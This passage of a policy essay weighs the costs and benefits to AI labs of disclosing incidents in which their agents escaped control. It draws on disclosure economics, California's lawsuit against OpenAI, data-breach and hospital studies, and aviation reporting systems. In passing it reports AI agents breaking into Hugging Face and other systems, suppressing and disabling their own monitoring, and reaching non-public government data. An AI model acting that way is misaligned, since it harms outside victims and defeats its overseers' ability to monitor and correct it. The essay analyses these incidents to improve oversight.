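Customers, investors and officials may also draw conclusions from a lab's silence. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) each considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to buyers, but can't lie about it. Both concluded that sensible buyers treat silence as bad news, which leads the seller to disclose.

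Suppose each lab has had between zero and ten incidents, with every number equally likely, and can prove its number at no cost. If every lab is silent, outsiders assume the average, which is five. Labs with four or fewer incidents gain by publishing, so they do. Outsiders can then infer that a silent lab has had between five and ten, so they assume 7.5, and labs with five, six or seven incidents publish too. This continues until only labs with ten incidents are silent, and outsiders can infer their number as well.

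Robert Verrecchia, in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), showed that the process stops early if disclosure itself harms the firm. Managers then publish only news good enough to outweigh the harm. Investors can't treat silence as the worst possible news, because some silent firms have only moderately bad news. Suppose publishing harms a lab's reputation as much as two extra incidents would. Labs with up to five incidents publish, those with six or more stay silent, and outsiders assume that a silent lab has had eight.

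Ronald Dye found another reason for silence in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). In his model, investors don't know whether a manager has any information, so a manager who withholds bad news can appear to have no news at all. Suppose again that publishing is free, but half the labs have never searched their records and outsiders can't tell which. Labs that have found six or more incidents stay silent. Because some silent labs don't know their own number, outsiders assume that a silent lab has had just under six incidents, which makes a lab that has found ten look much better than it should.

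Dye's model fits the summer of 2026 well. Google knew of three break-ins for about seven weeks, during which outsiders could not tell it apart from a lab that knew of none. Gregory Allen, a former director of strategy and policy at the US Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Gallagher and colleagues that Anthropic found its incidents "because they started looking for them". He added that nobody knew how widespread such hacking was.

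In Dye's model, managers don't choose whether they have information, but a lab can choose whether to search for incidents. In the example, searching for the first time would improve a lab's reputation by the equivalent of about 1.9 incidents on average, because the lab could publish a low number and withhold a high one. But the example omits the drawbacks of a real search. A lab that finds incidents may have to notify victims or report to a regulator, and it can no longer truthfully say that it knows of none. The search also creates documents that a plaintiff can demand. These drawbacks give a lab that expects to find many incidents the strongest reason not to search.

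A peer invitation can change this calculation by making outsiders more likely to think a lab has searched for incidents. If they now believe nine in ten labs have searched, they will assume a silent lab has had about 7.8 incidents. Labs with six or seven then do better by publishing, but those with eight or more still stay silent. Because silence now looks worse, the average gain from searching rises from about 1.9 to about 3.2. Labs that have never searched also come under pressure, even though they have hidden nothing.

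This works only if outsiders believe that other labs accepted the invitation. Anthropic asked for no reply, so its request gave outsiders little reason to change their estimate. If several labs publicly said that they had searched and which records they had covered, a lab that refused to say would start to look like Grossman's silent seller. Someone would have to check those statements, because Grossman's argument holds only if sellers can't lie.

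### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

OpenAI's experience gives other labs a reason to be cautious. In August, the California Attorney General's Office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. It served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September, according to its notice *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

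The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It alleges that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. No court had ruled on either claim when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

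The suit's most quoted figure came from OpenAI, which, according to the complaint, told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* described them as cyber incidents. IBTimes UK cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. The public doesn't know how many of them affected anyone outside the company.

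OpenAI was also a source for much of the other evidence. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the suit cites two of the company's publications. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The table lists where the information behind the main allegations first appeared, as far as the public record shows.

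| Allegation | Where the information came from | Could the state have learned it without OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's | The attack, yes; whose models did it, perhaps |
| OpenAI missed warning signs in the weeks before | OpenAI's August report | Probably only through a subpoena |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general's office | Probably only through a subpoena |
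| Agents could disable monitoring | OpenAI's October report | Probably only through a subpoena |
| Agents reached non-public Australian government data | OpenAI's review of its records | Only if Australia had noticed |
| Agents attacked a repository of software packages | Outsiders, before OpenAI acknowledged it | Yes |

The October report is the best example of disclosure putting a lab at a disadvantage. No outsider was likely to discover that agents inside OpenAI could switch off their own monitoring, and the finding is useful to every lab that runs such agents. California now presents it as evidence that OpenAI's promises about safety were deceptive. A lawyer at another lab could reasonably advise colleagues to keep such a finding private. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) even places OpenAI's description of the Hugging Face attack as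 a "warning shot" beside the state's accusations.

But the complaint also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the complaint's description of OpenAI's response to subpoenas, which included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He told NPR that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major lab had identified.

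The claim of deception depends on the difference between what OpenAI promised and what later came out. The complaint says the company assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight. A lab can reduce its risk of such a claim by making more modest promises, without disclosing less about its incidents.

The state is asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. It has named two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, the total would be $400,000. A court could count violations differently, for instance by counting misleading statements. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those remedies could cost the company much more than the penalties.

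Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but in November he sued only OpenAI. If the state were punishing disclosure itself, Anthropic's long July post would have made it an obvious target. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's known incidents were more numerous and in some respects more serious, and the state may not have finished examining Anthropic.

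### Federal inquiries and the effect on business

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also been investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. If so, that disclosure didn't cause the inquiry, though the labs' reports may have given the FTC more to ask about.

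Senators have responded more directly to particular incidents. In September Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Richard Blumenthal demanded a full list of escapes. A senator also sent questions to Meta, two days after it confirmed a breach that the press had reported first. These incidents drew political attention once they were public, whether or not the company had disclosed them voluntarily. A lab that could have kept its incident secret would have avoided these questions, but waiting until a newspaper reported the breach did not spare Meta from them.

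No published figures show that OpenAI or Anthropic lost customers or investment because of disclosure. The Los Angeles Times cites an August report that California had attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to those two companies. Investors probably committed most of this money before the July disclosures, so the figure is a poor test of how they reacted.

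Anthropic's planned share offering should eventually provide better evidence of whether disclosure puts a lab at a disadvantage. According to a caption in Hoefer's article, the company filed a Form S-1 in late October, about three months after its post. A US company submits this form before it first sells shares to the public. The incidents did not stop Anthropic from filing. Whether they will lower the price investors pay is unknown, and it may be impossible to separate their effect from that of everything else investors know about the company.

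### What happened to companies that announced data breaches

Data breaches have a much longer record than AI security incidents. Researchers usually measure their cost with an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with the price expected from movements in the wider market. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) covers 66 announcements between 1996 and 2001. The companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days.

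Studies of later and differently chosen samples found smaller losses. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that share prices fell by about 0.6% around the announcement, an effect that lost statistical significance within days. The type of breach also matters. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou, 2003) found a clear fall when outsiders had reached confidential data, but no significant reaction to other breaches.

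These studies measure how investors respond to bad news, not what a company loses by volunteering it. Amir, Levi and Livne came closer to measuring that loss in *Do Firms Underreport Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). They compared attacks that companies disclosed themselves with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 0.7% in the month a company disclosed an attack, and by about 3.6% in the month outsiders discovered a withheld one.

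Substituting these figures for the 3 and 10 in the two-lab example understates the chance of exposure needed to make publishing worthwhile. It gives about one in five, but the researchers concluded that managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks, which would have cost more even if the company had announced them. They also estimated that managers disclosed an attack when investors already thought there was about a 40% chance that one had occurred. This is what Dye's theory would predict, since silence gives less protection once outsiders suspect a company has something to hide.

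There is less evidence about AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent study by Jiang and colleagues, who found that share prices react less to an AI incident if the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. But warning investors in advance is much easier than admitting a particular failure.

The breach studies are also a limited guide for labs because the companies in them were mostly victims of an attack. In the July incidents, the labs' own models carried out the attacks, and customers and regulators may be less forgiving of that. OpenAI and Anthropic also had no publicly traded shares in July, so nobody can run the same test on their announcements.

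### Hospitals that admitted their errors

Hospitals offer a closer parallel, because they have to decide whether to admit harm they caused. Lawyers traditionally advised them to say little, for fear of lawsuits. In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System instead began to look for medical errors, tell patients about them, and offer compensation when it concluded that it was at fault. The programme was fully in place by 2003.

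*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared claims against a health system before and after it introduced the program, using records from 1995 to 2007.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
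| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

The average monthly cost of liability also fell by about 59%. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years of the study. The researchers said their design could not establish that the programme caused the improvements. They also warned that the results might not apply elsewhere, because the system employed its own doctors and had its own insurance company, which made it easier to accept responsibility and settle.

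A later study had a better design and found less benefit. *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (Kachalia and colleagues, 2018) compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with hospitals that did not. At some of the four, trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved after the change. Other outcomes showed no significant difference, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. Admitting errors therefore did not bring the feared flood of lawsuits at these hospitals.

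The hospital evidence applies only partly to AI labs. The hospitals told the patient, apologised and offered money where they were at fault, but they didn't publish a detailed account for competitors to read. The nearest equivalent for a lab is to notify a victim quickly and pay for the damage. The hospital studies suggest that this probably wouldn't lead more victims to sue. They give little reason to expect the same of a suit like California's, because a state attorney general acts for the public and has no personal claim that the lab could settle with an apology and a payment.

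### How rarely companies tell investors about AI incidents

If disclosing AI incidents were clearly good for business, we would expect companies to do it often. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measured how often incidents appear in the documents that US-listed companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The study began with 1,389 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based largely on press reports. It could match 307 of these to 21 listed companies, and it searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after each incident.

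| What the filings contained | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable description of the incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a legal consequence, such as a lawsuit | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

Given the sample size, the true share for the first row could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 3.3%. The general language was often vague, and the filing mentioned both the kind of technology and the kind of harm involved for only 84 of the 278 incidents in the third row. To check for disclosures their keyword searches had missed, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 incidents from the last two rows and found none.

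The few incidents that companies disclosed had usually led to legal proceedings or a measurable financial loss. Zillow reported a loss of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car company, Cruise. The study found no sign that companies were more likely to disclose severe incidents, but with only seven substantive disclosures, it could easily have missed such a pattern.

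Allmendinger and colleagues found much the same with a larger sample. They matched 1,901 incidents to companies' SEC filings and found that the companies themselves had reported only 33, or 1.7%.

Neither study shows that companies broke the law or deliberately hid anything. US securities law requires a company to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and a single chatbot failure may not matter to an investor in Alphabet. Chincholikar and Chawla also excluded press releases and company blogs, so a post like Anthropic's would not have counted. Their sample contains only incidents that were already public, so the companies had little left to hide, yet they almost never described the incidents to investors. The most likely explanation is that they saw no benefit in describing them and expected no penalty for leaving them out.

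Both studies covered Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, which were private companies. Allmendinger and colleagues note that OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Once Anthropic sells shares to the public, it will have to describe its risks in filings that carry legal liability. A company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. In 2018 Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million after the SEC charged it with failing to disclose a large data breach. A year later, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million for misleading investors about the misuse of users' data. Both companies were penalized for what they had failed to tell investors, so the penalties raised the financial cost of staying silent without making honest disclosure more expensive.

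## Whether shared incident reports prevent repeat accidents in other industries

A lab that discloses an incident accepts bad press and legal risk partly so that other labs can avoid the same failure. The labs' accounts are only a few months old, so it is too early to tell whether they help other labs do that, but aviation has collected incident reports for 50 years.

### How the US aviation system works

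On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots told their company, but there was no way to pass the warning to other airlines. Linda Connell, who later ran the national reporting system, gives a slightly different account in *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an association of US pilots and aircraft owners. She says United had also told the industry's regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which didn't know what to do with the information.

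The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975. An early FAA form promised not to discipline anyone for most incidents reported within five days. Connell says the scheme received no reports in its first six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that another organization had to receive the reports, so NASA took over that role in April 1976. The new Aviation Safety Reporting System soon averaged about 400 reports a month. The FAA also strengthened its promise of leniency, so the change of recipient may not explain all of the increase.

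Anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, can report a hazard or a mistake on a form with a detachable strip for their name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and staff combine reports of the same event into one record. An analyst may phone the reporter for clarification. NASA then returns the strip as proof of the report, removes identifying details and destroys the original. The analysts are not allowed to hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline. The FAA pays for the system but has agreed not to ask for the reports.

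The FAA waives fines and licence suspensions in return for a report, under conditions listed in its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The violation must have been inadvertent, and it must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the person in violation during the previous five years. The person must report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA can still record a violation using evidence from other sources. If a report describes an accident or a crime, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name attached.

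When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an anonymised alert to whoever can fix it. By the end of 2023 it had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA can't order recipients to act, but some have. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that pilots could misread in bad weather, and the FAA arranged to correct a chart that disagreed with another chart. A solar power plant in the California desert moved its mirrors after pilots reported blinding glare.

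### Mandatory and voluntary reports in Europe

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) requires aviation staff to report certain events, such as near-collisions and structural defects, and sets up voluntary channels for everything else. National authorities send the reports to a central database that safety regulators and accident investigators across the EU can search.

| | US system | EU regulation |
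|---|---|---|
| Duty to report | None | Mandatory for listed events, voluntary for others |
| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | 72 hours for staff, and 72 hours for their employer, to report listed events |
| Recipient | NASA | Usually the employer, then a national authority or the EU's aviation safety agency |
| Protection | No fine or suspension if the conditions are met | No proceedings over inadvertent violations known only from a report, subject to national criminal law |
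| What the public gets | Selected anonymised reports, studies and a newsletter | Yearly national reviews with combined, anonymised data |

The EU does not protect people who were grossly negligent or broke the rules deliberately, and victims can still sue. An airline can request information from the database, but it normally gets details only about its own equipment or operations. Any other information is combined or anonymised, and the airline can't pass it on without consent. Under the regulation, reports should also not be used as a benchmark of safety performance, so an airline should not look worse for reporting thoroughly.

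### Whether reporting reduces accidents

The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) tried to measure the effect of the European rules. It used data from 2009 to 2015 to forecast how many reports would have been filed up to 2019 without the regulation, allowing for growth in air traffic. The actual number rose well above the forecast, from just over 200,000 in 2015 to 291,458 in 2019, and the reports were about 10% more complete.

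The Commission could not show that better reporting prevented accidents. It thought better reporting might have helped indirectly, but called this "impossible to conclude with certainty". Airliners rarely crash, so it is hard to tell a real improvement from chance. If a region averages five fatal accidents a year and a reporting system prevents one in five of them, the expected number over five years falls from 25 to 20. But even with no improvement, chance alone would produce 20 or fewer about 19% of the time. Aircraft, training and air traffic control also change over five years, and no similar group of European countries was left outside the rules for comparison.

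The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of accidents. Reports to NASA fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. A rise in reports can mean more danger, more flights or greater honesty among staff. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an online reference article, warns against drawing statistical conclusions from the number of reports alone.

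The best evidence for these systems is therefore the individual hazards that people removed after a report. In Los Angeles, a pilot noticed the painted marking, an analyst passed on the warning, and the airport agreed to change it, though nobody can show that the marking would have caused a crash. A lab could provide similar evidence by saying which competitor's report led it to change a sandbox, and what it changed. Anthropic came close when it said that OpenAI's announcement had prompted its review.

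### Learning from a competitor's failure

*Failing to Learn?* (2010), by Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai, examined orbital rocket launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. It tested whether a launch organisation's earlier successes and failures, and those of others in the industry, helped to predict whether its next launch would fail. Organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and what they learned from failures lasted longer. They also learned from other organisations' failures.

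*Learning from Complexity* (2002), by Pamela Haunschild and Bilian Ni Sullivan, measured learning at US commercial airlines by their later accident rates. Airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. Haunschild and Sullivan thought varied causes made airlines investigate more deeply, when they might otherwise have blamed the pilot each time. The benefit appeared mainly among specialist airlines. Generalist airlines, which had more complex operations, learned more from other airlines' experience.

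Both studies found that companies learned something from competitors' failures, but the airline study found this mainly in one kind of company. The leading AI labs look more like the generalists, since each runs many models, tests and products, though the comparison is loose. Neither study isolated the effect of a reporting system. Rocket explosions are hard to hide, and US investigators publish detailed reports on airline accidents, so competitors could learn from these failures without anyone volunteering information. The studies suggest that companies can learn from each other's failures, but don't show whether a company's own account would be enough to learn from.

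The airline study also suggests that a varied set of reports is more useful than a large one. Readers may learn less from four labs' accounts of the same open connection at Irregular than from one account each of that connection, OpenAI's message board and the task that Claude Opus 4.6 could not quit.

### Information-sharing centres in computer security

Computer security is closer to the labs' situation, because the companies involved have secrets to protect and attackers can read whatever they publish. In 1998 the US government encouraged each major industry to set up an information sharing and analysis centre, where members could exchange warnings about attacks. Banks founded one of the first in 1999. Members usually share under confidentiality rules that determine who may see each warning.

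These centres have a free-rider problem, much like the two labs deciding whether to publish, because a member gets everyone else's warnings even if it contributes none. In a 2003 economic model, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that sharing could give companies the same security for less money, but that each company would be tempted to withhold its own information unless it had another incentive to share.

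Information sharing may depend heavily on a few contributors, as it did in Automated Indicator Sharing, a US government programme through which companies and agencies exchange technical signs of an attack. In 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency had stopped contributing. Participants had legal protection under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, but that alone did not produce a broad supply of reports.

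Competition may be less of an obstacle to sharing than it seems. Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose (2005) modelled two competing firms that choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share. Sharing was more valuable when the firms' products were closer substitutes. This result is theoretical, and it concerns companies that use security to protect their business, whereas an AI lab's incident report can also reveal something about the lab's product.

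### What the Cyber Safety Review Board achieved

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021. Its members, government officials and private specialists, investigated major cyber incidents and published their findings, but they had no power to demand evidence. The board completed three reviews, covering a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, a hacking group called Lapsus$, and a 2023 attack in which hackers linked to China read US officials' emails on Microsoft's servers.

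The Microsoft review, published in 2024, is the most useful precedent for AI labs. In September 2023, Microsoft published what it thought was the likely cause of the break-in. In November it told the review board that this account was inaccurate, but it did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked about it. The board concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every problem in the report, and Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

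The board, an outside body with no legal power to demand evidence, had thus obtained a correction and a public commitment from Microsoft. The pressure came partly from the prospect of a detailed public report, which a confidential system could not have provided. It is much less clear whether the board's work prevented later attacks, because Microsoft had begun a security programme before the report and nobody can tell which attacks would have happened without the board's work.

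The Trump administration cut the board in January 2025, as Mother Jones notes. The board had been investigating Chinese break-ins at US phone companies and never published its findings. An executive order had created the board, so a new administration could end it without asking Congress.

### How AI labs compare on the conditions for sharing

Aviation's experience suggests that incident reports should go to a body with no power to punish. AI labs partly have this, since October's voluntary federal practices have them report to NIST and the NSA, and NIST can't fine them. But labs also answer to the European Commission, which can fine them, and to California's attorney general, who used OpenAI's own count of its incidents in a lawsuit. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended a reporting system whose findings existing regulators could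 act on. That makes sense for serious harm, but labs will probably report fewer near-misses if the recipient can use the reports to build a case against them.

Shared categories let analysts recognise when two reports describe the same problem. Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting security incidents that involve AI agents. The federal definition of a control incident is a start, but people could still disagree about what to count.

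Labs have little protection when they report incidents. A safe harbour is a legal promise not to use a good-faith report, or to use only part of it, against the company or person that made it. Copying the FAA's version would not have helped with the July break-ins, because the FAA excludes accidents and crimes, and breaking into a stranger's computers seems closer to either of those than to a pilot's lapse. It would suit earlier warning signs much better. For example, OpenAI could have reported its agent's failed attempt on 8 May to break through Artifactory, two months before the attack on Hugging Face.

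The FAA's ten-day limit would also be worth copying. The ten days can start when a pilot *should* have known about a violation, so pilots can't protect themselves by failing to check. Under a similar rule, labs could lose protection if they ignored an alert or never searched their records, which could give them a reason to accept Anthropic's invitation.

People who send reports also need to hear what came of them. In Europe, 23 of 25 industry representatives at a workshop told the European Commission that it was unclear what happened to their reports. National authorities complained that collecting and processing reports left little time to analyse them. NIST could have the same problem if it collects transcripts faster than its staff can read them. By mid-November there was no public sign that NIST had sent labs a lesson from another lab's report, but its practices were only a month old.

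AI labs are best placed to meet the condition on near-misses. A pilot's mistake may leave little trace unless the pilot reports it, but a lab has a transcript of each run and can search it months later. OpenAI's framework and the federal practices both cover events that harmed nobody, though California's law mostly does not. Labs must also keep the transcripts long enough. EU law requires some AI logs to be kept for six months, which Pustozerova and colleagues warn may be too short to catch a slow attack. Anthropic found its January break-in in August, and would have missed it if it had deleted its transcripts after six months.

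### Limits of the aviation comparison

Incident reports are harder to anonymise in AI than in aviation, because aviation has thousands of organisations and only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. NASA can replace an airport's name with "ZZZ" and still publish a useful account. A report about a lab whose unreleased model attacked a platform for sharing AI models would identify OpenAI however carefully an analyst edited it. The European Commission found a milder version of this problem in small aviation organisations, where colleagues could work out from the circumstances who was involved. A confidential system for AI labs would therefore have to rely more on restricting who reads a report and less on removing names.

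AI systems also change much faster than aircraft. An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, so a warning about it stays useful, but a lab may replace a model within months. Whether we can learn much about one agent from an incident with another is an open research question, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. Lessons about open internet connections, shared company names and ignored alerts should last longer than lessons about how Mythos 5 reasons, because they concern how people set up and supervise tests.

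Airlines compete fiercely, but mostly over routes, prices and service. They buy aircraft from the same few manufacturers and don't win customers by keeping safety knowledge secret. AI labs compete over the technology involved in their incidents, so a full transcript might show a rival how a model plans a long task as well as how it went wrong. Pilots also have a personal reason to want incident reporting to work, because they are on the aircraft. By contrast, the July break-ins harmed outsiders, who can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

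The FAA can encourage pilots to report incidents by offering to waive penalties, because it can take away their licences. No US agency licenses AI labs, so the same offer would give them little reason to report where no law provides for penalties. California's lawsuit has made penalties more likely, but a federal agency can't promise that a state won't sue. A safe harbour for labs that report incidents would therefore need legislation.

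Aviation's record supports sharing incident reports much more clearly than it supports publishing all of them. The public can read only about 7% of the reports NASA receives, according to AOPA, and those have names removed. The EU requires even less public disclosure. After an accident, however, investigators independent of the airline and the manufacturer publish a detailed account that names both. A lab following aviation's example could report its near-misses to a confidential system, but it would also have to let independent investigators publish their findings about a break-in.
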